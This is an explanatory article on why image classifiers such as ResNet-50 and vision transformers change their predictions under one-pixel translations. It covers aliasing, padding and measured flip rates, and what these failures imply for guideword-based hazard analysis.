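# Sensitivity of image classifiers to small translations and natural dataset shift, and what it means for hazard definitions

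## Image classifiers, test accuracy and guideword hazard analysis

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "strawberry" or "container ship". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets using labelled photographs. These networks have two weaknesses that ordinary testing does not reveal. Moving or resizing a picture by one pixel can change its label, even though people cannot see the difference, and accuracy falls on newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object. Both weaknesses matter to engineers who build classifiers into vehicles and machines. A long-established way of searching for hazards begins with physical things that might go wrong in front of the camera, such as too little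 light or an object half hidden behind another, so an analyst using it has no obvious reason to list a one-pixel shift.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and outputs one score per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores z into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The predicted class is the one with the largest pᵢ.

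Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter matches. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0 0 5 5 0 0 into the feature map 0 5 0 −5 0. Networks commonly then set negative values to zero, which leaves 0 5 0 0 0. If the bright patch moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0 0 5 0 0, which is the same map shifted one place to the right.

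Pooling replaces each window of a feature map with one number, its maximum or average. In global average pooling, the window is the entire map, so both maps above give the same result, 1. A layer's stride is the distance between neighboring positions where it computes a value. With a stride of 2, the layer skips every other position, so the output map is half as wide and half as high.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, whose 50-layer member, ResNet-50, is used in many of the experiments on this subject. Its first convolution has a stride of 2 and reduces the width from 224 to 112. A max-pooling layer halves that to 56, and later layers reduce it to 28, 14 and finally 7. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) gives the total reduction as 2⁵, so one step across a final feature map corresponds to 32 pixels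 in the input image. The network has 2,048 of these final maps. Global average pooling reduces each map to one number, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which does not use convolution. The network divides an image into square patches, so a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches yields 196 of them. A trained linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, that marks the patch's position. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector using a weighted mixture of all the others. An extra vector, the classification token, passes through the layers with the patches, and the network uses its final state to make the prediction.

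This design has no built-in mechanism for treating a moved object as the same object. If the content moves by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. If it moves by a whole patch, it is paired with different position embeddings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch, but they found that it could do so given enough data. When trained only on the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, the field's standard collection, their transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pre-training on between 14 and 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks, and the strongest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet in 2020.

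### Why translation invariance seemed assured

In this literature, a translation shifts the content of an image horizontally or vertically by some number of pixels. A network is translation invariant if such a shift leaves its output unchanged. The claim that a layered network can have this property predates modern networks. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a network that alternates two kinds of cell. S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells on one plane detect the same feature at different places, much as a convolution applies one filter everywhere. Each C-cell receives signals from a small neighbourhood of S-cells and responds if at least one of them fires, so it keeps responding when the feature moves slightly and a different S-cell detects it. This tolerance grows with each successive pair of layers until, in Fukushima's words, the response of the last C-cells "is not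 affected by the pattern's position at all".

The evidence for that sentence was a simulation with an input of 16 by 16 cells. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions. The network also worked with all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen parameters and presentation order. The planes shrank with depth, from 16 cells across to 10, 8, 6, 2 and finally 1, so this ancestor of today's networks already discarded positions from layer to layer.

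Azulay and Weiss (2018) give the modern version of the argument in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They write r(x) for the response of a feature detector at position x. If translating the picture only translates r, then the sum of r(x) over all positions stays the same, and the final layer receives the same numbers from global average pooling as before. The pixel row above is an example. The proof assumes nothing about training, so it also covers pictures unlike any in the training set. It does assume a stride of 1 throughout, and it can fail with larger strides for a reason that the sampling theorem of signal processing makes precise.

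Data augmentation, in which engineers train the network on randomly altered copies of the photographs, gave a second reason for confidence. Kaiming He and colleagues resized each photograph so that its shorter side had a random length between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut out a 224-pixel square at a random place and sometimes mirrored it. They ran up to 600,000 training steps with 256 pictures in each, or about 120 passes over the 1.28 million photographs. A dog in one photograph therefore appeared many times at different positions and sizes, always with the same correct label. A network that changed its answer with the dog's position would have had a higher training error.

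This second argument gives a weaker guarantee than the first. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns that resemble the training images. Augmentation can teach a network partial invariance, but experiments are needed to find out how far this extends to photographs outside the training set.

### ImageNet and test accuracy

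Nearly all the experiments use the subset of ImageNet from a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers built it. They queried Flickr and other image search engines in several languages and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each photograph showed the intended object. Since 2012 the collection has had 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

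Each photograph has one label even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier that answers "apple" is then marked wrong. For this reason the competition used a lenient score that allowed five guesses. Later work mostly reports top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, note that the five-guess score saturates with modern networks, while top-1 accuracy still shows improvements. The organisers do not publish the labels of the 100,000 test images, so the top-1 figures in research papers usually refer to the 50,000 validation images.

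Photographs vary in shape, but the network takes a square input of fixed size. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) follows the usual test procedure, which is to resize each photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels and keep the central 224-pixel square. This discards a little over two fifths of the area of a 4:3 photograph. It also means that the network is tested on only one crop of each photograph. The score doesn't measure whether the network would classify a crop one pixel to the left correctly, although that crop would be just as good a picture of the subject.

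Test accuracy works like an opinion poll. If the test images are a random sample from some population of pictures, and nobody used them to build the model, then accuracy on them estimates accuracy across the whole population. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models is very unlikely to be due to chance. The organisers of ImageNet met the sampling condition almost by construction, since they collected one pool of new images and split it at random into validation and test sets. Accuracy on one set should therefore carry over to the other. It may not carry over to photographs that somebody else takes next year, and the standard error doesn't measure that uncertainty.

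### Dataset shift and adversarial examples

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of images a model was trained or tested on and the distribution it now receives, meaning that the joint probability P(x, y) of image x and label y has changed. The shift can be natural, where nobody has tampered with the images but the photographers, rooms and cameras are different. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, list the failure of learned models outside their training distribution among the known obstacles to using them in vehicles, and add that the models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in training.

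The standard ImageNet recipe introduces a small shift between training and testing. Random cropping in training tends to magnify objects, while the central crop in testing does not. Touvron and colleagues calculated that an object appears in testing at about 80% of its average training size, and in extreme cases at a third of it. For a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops, top-1 accuracy rose from 77.0% when tested at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, with the same weights. If a preprocessing mismatch can lower accuracy by more than a percentage point on photographs from the same collection, larger differences between collections could plausibly lower it too.

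Sensitivity to translation is a different kind of failure, and accuracy can miss it altogether. Photographers do not aim their cameras with single-pixel precision, so translating every photograph in a test set by one pixel produces a set that is statistically much the same. A classifier that scored 75% on the original set should score about 75% on the translated one, but it may misclassify different images. In the extreme case, the 25% it gets wrong before the translation and the 25% it gets wrong afterwards do not overlap, so its answer changes on half of all the images while its accuracy stays the same.

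Sensitivity to small translations also differs from the better-known problem of adversarial examples, in which someone searches for a change that fools the model, usually one computed for a particular picture with access to the model. Finding such a change shows that it exists, but not how often anything like it would occur without an adversary. Azulay and Weiss draw this contrast for their own experiments. They fix a one-pixel change in advance, apply it to every picture and count how often the prediction changes. This gives a frequency, which is the quantity a safety engineer can use, provided that similar small movements occur in service.

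### Hazard analysis with guidewords

Safety engineers had methods for searching for failures long before they had classifiers. One of them, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), comes from the chemical process industry. The international guide to it is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), and the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) gives a fuller public account. A team of about five to eight people, chaired by someone independent of the operator, goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe. They combine a parameter such as flow or temperature with a guideword (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse or other than) to name a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough.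 In this scheme, a hazard is a deviation that could lead to injury, damage or some other loss.

In the Department's example, an imaginary kerosene refinery, one entry pairs the parameter "flow in the feed pipe" with the guideword "high", which plant engineers call "more". The deviation is too much flow, and a possible cause is a faulty flow controller. The consequence is that liquid rises in the distillation column until it floods one of the lines and the column stops operating. The team asks for an independent high-flow alarm and moves on to the guideword "low".

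The New South Wales Department of Planning claims that the guidewords ensure that the questions explore "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". It also says that the choice of guidewords strongly influences whether a study succeeds, which is slightly at odds with the first claim. The first claim is at least plausible for a pipe, because flow has a documented intended value and can depart from it in only a limited number of ways.

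A trained classifier has no such document. Molloy and McDermid point out that developers do not explicitly specify what a learned model should do; the model acquires its function from data, which they call a challenge for classical safety engineering. An analyst can get around this difficulty by applying the guidewords to the physical conditions under which an image is taken, as the computer-vision checklist CV-HAZOP does. For example, if the parameter is the brightness of the light and the guideword is "less", the deviation is too little light. A possible cause is a failed street lamp, and the consequence is that the system misses a pedestrian. Each entry is a physical deviation, meaning a departure from the expected value of some describable property of the scene, the light, the air or other medium, or the camera.

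The same analysis is harder to apply to a one-pixel translation. The light is as expected, nothing hides the object, and the camera works properly. The analyst could enter "position of the object in the frame" as a parameter, but no position is the intended one, so there is no deviation for a guideword to describe. New photographs of ordinary household objects, taken by other people in other rooms, may not contain an obvious deviation either. If classifiers fail without any physical deviation that an analyst would name, a list of such deviations does not guarantee that the analyst has covered every failure.

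## Why subsampling makes a network sensitive to small translations

A network with a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling at the end is translation invariant because every layer before the pooling is translation equivariant: moving its input moves its output by the same distance and changes nothing else, at least away from the edges of the picture. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, put the argument in one line, where f is the chain of layers before the pooling, g the pooling, T a translation and x any picture:

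g(f(Tx)) = g(T f(x)) = g(f(x)).

Subsampling breaks the left equality, which holds only if f is equivariant. In the earlier example, the bright patch produced the feature map 0 5 0 0 0, and 0 0 5 0 0 after it moved one pixel. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only the first, third and fifth values, so these maps become 0 0 0 and 0 5 0. Global average pooling then gives 0 for the first and about 1.7 for the second, so the patch has no effect on the pooled value at its original position.

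Max-pooling with a stride has the same flaw. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, takes the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and replaces each successive pair with its maximum, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row moves by one pixel, and the pixel that drops off one end reappears at the other, the result is 1 1 1 1. This movement is called a circular translation, and it is convenient for theory because nothing enters or leaves the picture.

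Signal-processing researchers knew of the problem decades ago. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied wavelet transforms, which use convolution and subsampling to split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail. They wrote, "We cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and ...". The exception is a translation by a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system. To illustrate the problem, they chose a signal whose transform had a single nonzero value, in one of three bands. When they moved the signal by one sample, its transform had nonzero values scattered within and across the bands.

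Subsampling factors multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss put the total at 60 for Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the networks they tested. They therefore expect exact invariance only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is true of 1 in 60² = 3,600 translations. The figure of 60 looks too high. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues, 2016) shows grids that shrink from 35 positions across to 17 and then 8. Eight positions spaced 60 pixels apart would span 420 pixels, but the input is only 299 pixels wide. Five halvings would fit, giving a factor of 32, as in ResNet-50, and exact invariance for 1 in 1,024 translations. The argument still holds with the smaller factor, since one pixel is not a multiple of 32 either.

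Zhang observed this pattern in a trained version of VGG, a plain chain of convolutions with five max-pooling layers, using images 32 pixels wide. For every circular translation, Zhang compared the feature maps of the translated image with the translated feature maps of the original. The two matched perfectly in every layer before the first subsampling. After it, they did so only when the translation was a multiple of two pixels, and each later subsampling doubled that multiple.

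### The sampling theorem

Any row of values is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Smooth patterns need only low frequencies, while sharp edges and isolated spikes need high ones. By the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, the sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in a signal for the samples to capture it completely. A layer with stride s keeps every s-th value, which gives 1/s samples per pixel, so its input must not contain waves with more than 1/(2s) cycles per pixel. For a stride of 2, the shortest wave allowed takes four pixels to complete a cycle.

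When a wave is too fine for the sampling grid, subsampling makes it look like a coarser one, a distortion called aliasing. For example, sampling every second pixel of the row 1 0 1 0 1 0 gives 1 1 1 or 0 0 0, depending on where the sampling starts, so fine stripes become a uniformly bright or dark area.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows how aliasing affects translation. With 10 samples across a picture, a wave of 7 cycles looks like a wave of 7 − 10 = −3 cycles, where the minus sign means it runs the other way. Translating the samples therefore moves this wave by −3/7 of the proper distance, that is, backwards. The same effect makes wheels seem to turn backwards on film. The paper also proves a formula for the resulting error. Up to constants, each wave contributes its squared strength multiplied by the squared gap between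 its true and apparent frequencies, which here is (−3 − 7)² = 100. A wave below the limit keeps its frequency and contributes nothing.

### Shiftable feature maps

A subsampled system can still have a weaker property, which Simoncelli and colleagues named shiftability and Azulay and Weiss carried over to neural networks. Suppose a layer samples a feature map r(x) at grid positions xᵢ that lie s pixels apart. The map is shiftable if linear interpolation from the samples recovers its value at every position x, including the positions that the layer deleted:

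r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed interpolation function that spreads each sample over its surroundings. By the sampling theorem, the map is shiftable if and only if r contains no frequency above the limit.

Global pooling over the sampling grid is then translation invariant. To prove it, sum the formula over all positions x and swap the order of summation:

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

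The inner sum Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) adds up the whole bump wherever its centre lies, so it equals the same constant K for every i. By the stride-1 argument, the left-hand side stays the same when the picture moves, so the sum over the grid must stay the same too, even though the individual samples change.

Whether a real feature map meets the condition depends on how sharply its filter is tuned. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector that fires only when some part of an object is exactly at the centre of its window. Its feature map is a spike, full of high frequencies, and with a stride of 2 the spike is lost whenever it falls between two samples. If the detector also responds a little more weakly when the part is slightly off-centre, its feature map is a broad hump, which can survive subsampling. The result also holds for transformations that move different regions by different amounts, provided each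 detector's window stays within one region. A small change of size is approximately such a transformation.

### Blurring and nonlinearity

The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling, because averaging each value with its neighbours weakens the high frequencies. In Zhang's example, this means computing the maximum at every position, averaging each maximum with its two neighbours using weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and then deleting every second value. The original row gives ½ 1 ½ 1 and the moved row gives ¾ ¾ ¾ ¾. Both add up to 3, whereas the results without blurring added up to 2 and 4.

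In a linear system, blurring the input picture once, to the limit set by the total subsampling factor, would make every later feature map shiftable. A convolution can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in its input but cannot add new ones, so no later layer could bring back a frequency that the blur removed.

Neural networks are not linear, and nonlinear steps create new frequencies. For example, squaring sin θ produces a wave of twice the original frequency, because sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2. The usual nonlinear step in networks is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This gives a wave sharp corners, which contain arbitrarily high frequencies.

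Azulay and Weiss illustrate the consequence with a signal of seven values. They blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value and apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5. The table shows these steps for a spike and for the same spike moved by one place.

| Step | Spike | Sum | Moved spike | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
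| After sampling | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After ReLU(x − 5) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

The paper gives the last row as 0 and 6, but the 6 should be 1, since ReLU(6 − 5) = 1. The sums differ with either value, so global pooling no longer gives an invariant result, even though the blur came before the subsampling.

The blur in this example is imperfect, but a better one would not help. Simoncelli and colleagues proved that a system is shiftable if and only if the sum of the squares of its outputs stays constant under translation, for any input. In the sampled row, the squares add up to 32 for one position of the spike and 38 for the other, so the blur let through some frequencies too high for the sampling rate, although Azulay and Weiss call the system shiftable up to that point. In an appendix, they repeat the calculation with an ideal filter, which removes all such frequencies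 and leaves the rest unchanged. The samples are then a single 1 among zeros for one position, and an endless row with −0.21, 0.64, 0.64, −0.21 at its centre for the other. The values in each row add up to 1, and so do their squares, as shiftability requires. A threshold between 0.64 and 1 still leaves part of the first row and nothing of the second.

Nonlinear steps make a network sensitive to translations by a fraction of a pixel, even if it never subsamples. The stride-1 proof covers only whole-pixel translations, and Michaeli and colleagues point out that a moving camera rarely shifts the scene by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a paper on networks that generate images, traces the problem to the pixel grid. On a continuous image, any function that acts on each point separately commutes with translation, but the grid cannot hold all the frequencies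 that a ReLU adds. Michaeli and colleagues show that a polynomial of degree d widens the range of frequencies only d-fold. Computing it on a temporary grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine, and filtering before returning to the original grid, therefore avoids harmful aliasing. For a ReLU, no finite grid is fine enough to remove aliasing entirely.

### Patch grids and position codes in vision transformers

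The first step of a vision transformer is equivalent to a strided convolution. The network cuts the picture into patches of p × p pixels and maps each patch linearly to a vector, which Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* is the same as applying filters p pixels wide with a stride of p. With patches 16 pixels wide, the network subsamples by a factor of 16 in a single step. A blur strong enough to prevent aliasing here would also remove much of the fine detail before later layers could use it.

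In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) describe the effect by counting the sets of patch vectors an image can produce. A one-dimensional image split into patches of length L has L different sets, one for each position of the patch grid. A circular translation by L pixels gives the same vectors, each moved one place along, but a smaller translation gives a different set. In two dimensions, 16-pixel patches give 16² = 256 sets.

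Position codes can break equivariance even when the image moves by a whole patch. The position embeddings of the original vision transformer are absolute codes, which means each belongs to one numbered place. Relative codes depend only on the distance between two patches, and sources disagree about whether they preserve equivariance. Michaeli and Soudry say they do for whole-patch translations, but *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists both kinds of code among the parts that break it. The disagreement seems to be about what happens at the edges of the image. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues explain that ordinary relative codes do not fit circular translations, which can move two neighbouring patches to opposite ends of the image. For a one-pixel translation the disagreement hardly matters, because the contents of the patches change whichever code is used.

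The same two papers disagree about normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* counts them as equivariant, while Michaeli and Soudry count them as a source of error. Both can be right, depending on the size of the translation. The layers apply one rule to every patch vector, so moving the vectors by whole places preserves equivariance. But rescaling each vector by its own factor is a nonlinear step, and it causes aliasing when the translation is a fraction of a patch.

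Later designs add further grids. Swin, for example, is a transformer that limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches. It places those windows on a fixed grid, so a translation preserves their contents only if it is a multiple of the window size. Swin also merges groups of neighbouring patches between stages, and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues prove that this merging is another strided convolution.

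Gruver and colleagues checked where the errors arise in trained networks. They used 100 ImageNet pictures to compute how fast the output changes as a picture begins to move, and how much each layer contributes to this rate. In vision transformers, the patch step contributed the most, and the other nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear steps, as the theory suggests.

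### Padding and absolute position

Near the edge of an image, a filter extends past the border. Most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros (zero padding) so that the feature map keeps its size. A convolutional network can use these zeros to detect where an object is, which a translation-invariant network could not do.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch in either the top left or the bottom right of a picture and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by a ReLU and global max-pooling. It succeeded every time. A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose a filter gives each position the value of its right-hand neighbour. A bright pixel at the right end of the row then moves one place left, so the maximum over the row is 1. A bright pixel at the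 left end moves off the edge, so the maximum is 0. Pooling discards the position of a response, but the pixel's position has already determined whether there is a response.

The effect reaches far from the edges of the picture because deep networks stack many filters. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels, put each in one of two opposite corners of a black square, and added wider and wider black borders. A ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the 112 pixels from the centre of a 224-pixel picture to its nearest edge. Filters trained on ImageNet carried information about position further inwards than random filters did. The experiment shows that networks can extract position when doing so helps with a task, but it does not prove that ordinary classifiers rely on it.

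In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) come closer to answering that question. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small extra layer to produce, from the feature maps, a left-to-right brightness gradient unrelated to the picture's content. The correlation with the correct gradient was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, against 0.01 when the extra layer worked on the raw picture. So the networks carried position information even though they had been trained only to classify. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation to 0.38.

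The studies agree that zero padding lets a network encode position, but they disagree about whether it can do so without padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, concludes that it cannot. Kayhan and van Gemert rank unpadded convolution as the most prone to encoding position, based on how often each pixel enters the calculation. With a filter five pixels wide, an interior pixel enters five times, while a pixel at the very edge enters three times with zero padding and only once without padding. The remaining correlation of 0.38 also fits poorly with the claim that padding is the only source of position information, though VGG16 had learned its weights with padding, so removing it afterwards is not a clean test.

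Padding can also cause problems when combined with subsampling. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a ResNet with 224-pixel inputs, the subsampling layers effectively use the zero padding only along the top and left edges, and the filters become lopsided in training. Inputs of 225 pixels avoid this, and retraining ResNet-50 at that size raised its accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

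Alsallakh and colleagues began by investigating a traffic-light detector that found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a driving sequence and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift of the image as the car drove forward. They traced the failure to padding, which had left line-shaped artefacts in the feature maps and raised the score for "background" in a horizontal band. In one scene, a light inside the band got a detection score of 7%, and moving the whole picture up or down made the light detectable again. With padding that mirrors the pixels at the edge, the model could detect lights placed in that band. An analyst listing physical deviations would have found nothing wrong with the light, the weather or the camera.

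### What the theory leaves open

We can't predict from this how often a real classifier changes its answer. Suppose a network scores class a above class b by a margin m, and a translation changes the pooled features by a vector Δ. If w_a and w_b are the final-layer weights of the two classes, b overtakes a only when (w_b − w_a) · Δ > m. Aliasing explains why Δ can be nonzero, but the size of Δ depends on the learned weights, and m depends on both those weights and the photograph. Azulay and Weiss accept that training on randomly cropped pictures could in principle lead a network to learn smooth, shiftable feature maps. The proofs also give no exact result for realistic translations, in which part of the scene leaves the frame at one edge and new content enters at the other, as when a camera turns slightly.

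An engineer also can't tell from the architecture alone which network will be steadier. Gruver and colleagues measured 410 trained models and found no significant difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks at equal accuracy, although the transformers' patch grid would suggest that they do worse. More accurate models were more equivariant, and larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce the equivariance error by more than adding a blur to ResNet-50 did. The study measured how fast the output changes under a very small translation, but the trend was similar for translations of up to 10 pixels. Models of both kinds were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and the gap was wider for medical images very different from anything in the training set.

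## Experiments that move or resize an image by one pixel

Only experiments can establish how often aliasing changes a classifier's answer. The basic measure is the flip rate, the probability that a given small change to the image changes the top-scoring class. Some papers instead report consistency, which is one minus the flip rate. In 2018 and 2019, Azulay and Weiss published the measurements that started this line of research. They used 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and six networks that others had already trained. Three came from the software package Keras (VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121).

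### Four one-pixel protocols

Azulay and Weiss used four protocols to make pairs of images that people cannot tell apart. In the crop protocol, they cut a random square from a photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and did the same with a square shifted diagonally by one pixel. They drew the square's size and position from the distribution that engineers use in training, so the images resemble training images. The drawback is that the two images differ slightly at the edges.

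The embedding protocol shrinks the whole photograph until its shorter side measures 100 pixels, places it at a random position on a black 224-pixel square, and then moves it by one pixel. No part of the photograph leaves the picture, but few real photographs have such wide black borders. A third protocol, inpainting, fills the border with a weighted average of nearby pixels from the photograph. The fourth leaves the photograph in place on a black background and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101, so no part of the content moves by more than about a pixel.

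The table gives flip rates for two of the protocols.

| Network | Package | Crop | Black embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Under cropping, one version of ResNet-50 changes its prediction twice as often as the other. With 1,000 photographs the standard error is about one percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap. Both versions have essentially the same layers, so the likely causes are the trained weights and the way each package prepares its images. In Keras, VGG16 is less accurate than ResNet-50 (71.5% against 75.9%), but its predictions changed far less often. The link that Gruver and colleagues found between accuracy and equivariance is therefore a trend across many models, and an engineer cannot rely on it when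 choosing between two.

A flip would matter less if the top two classes had been almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the Keras ResNet-50, the average change was 9.3 percentage points with black embedding and 5.8 with cropping. These averages include all the photographs whose label stayed the same, so near-ties cannot fully explain the flips.

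To find the depth at which the sensitivity arises, they also fitted a new final layer to the output of each intermediate layer of the trained networks, which turned every depth into a classifier. Classifiers built on early layers flipped on fewer than 5% of images after a one-pixel translation, and the rate rose with depth. One would expect this pattern if each subsampling step and nonlinearity adds some aliasing. Early layers generally make poor classifiers, so the result also suggests that low accuracy does not by itself cause a high flip rate.

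### Photographer's bias and typical images

Azulay and Weiss argue that random cropping in training taught these networks to ignore a one-pixel translation, but only in typically composed photographs. People tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it, a habit known as photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the "Tibetan terrier" class, measured their positions and the distance between them, and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. After extending the analysis to all ImageNet categories, they called the collection extremely biased in the sizes and locations of its objects. A network can reach zero training error by being invariant within this narrow range, and the training procedure doesn't reward invariance outside it.

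Two experiments support this account. In one, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. When it was about 220 pixels and nearly filled the input, a one-pixel translation or rescaling changed the prediction about 10% of the time. When it was about 100 pixels, so that objects were much smaller than in training, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks.

The other experiment used 1,000 centrally cropped validation photographs, with no embedding. It correlated each photograph's pooled ResNet-50 features with those of every training photograph and averaged the ten highest correlations to score how typical the photograph was. Under the crop protocol, the flip rate approached zero for the most typical photographs and 30% for the least typical. The curves for three networks were similar, although the score came from only one of them. A network's confidence in its top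 class also predicted flips, but less well.

Typicality reflects the other objects in a picture as well as its framing. Azulay and Weiss describe a typical picture of a dog as a close-up, whereas an atypical one might show the dog at a distance with several other objects. ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so some of the flips on atypical photographs may be between two labels that a person would accept.

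An analyst using guidewords could capture part of this result. "More distance to the object" and "other objects as well as the expected one" are physical deviations that seem to make a classifier more sensitive to one-pixel changes.

### The objection that embedding is unnatural

Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that a flip rate near 30% on thumbnails in a black frame may seem irrelevant, because classifiers aren't normally trained or used on such images. They answer that full invariance would have to cover unusual patterns too, and that the networks clearly lack it.

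That is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know about images that occur in service. The crop results are more useful because they come from images prepared in the same way as the training images, and the networks still changed their predictions on about 5 to 14% of them. In the typicality experiment, rates were near 30% with cropping alone, so black borders are not necessary for a high rate.

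The objection does show that 30% is not a general failure rate. It is the rate for small objects on an artificial background, or for the least typical photographs in a test set. A system that mostly receives pictures of large, centred objects should change its predictions much less often. The average rate for any system depends on its mix of pictures, which its builders would have to measure.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

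Flips leave accuracy almost unchanged when changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change for Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that takes a picture and text as input and produces text. Each test item was a picture with a multiple-choice question. They compared the model's answers before and after circularly shifting the pictures left and right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels.

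| Before | After | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 16,538 |
| Right | Wrong | 694 |
| Wrong | Right | 618 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10,094 |

Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, but the answer changed in about 6.2% of comparisons, including changes from one wrong answer to another. When Wani and colleagues shrank the pictures to 90% of their size and enlarged them again, 7.9% of answers changed. This resizing corrected 106 answers and made 95 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose slightly.

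A classifier's error rates limit its flip rate. Let e₁ be the error rate on the original images, e₂ the error rate on the moved images, and F the flip rate. Assume that each image has one correct label, which the movement does not change. If the classifier gives different answers for an image and its moved copy, at least one answer is wrong. The share of images with an error on either version is at most e₁ + e₂, so F cannot exceed that sum.

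There is a lower limit too. An image can only contribute to a change in accuracy if its answer changes, so F is at least as large as the difference between the error rates. Together,

|e₂ − e₁| ≤ F ≤ e₁ + e₂.

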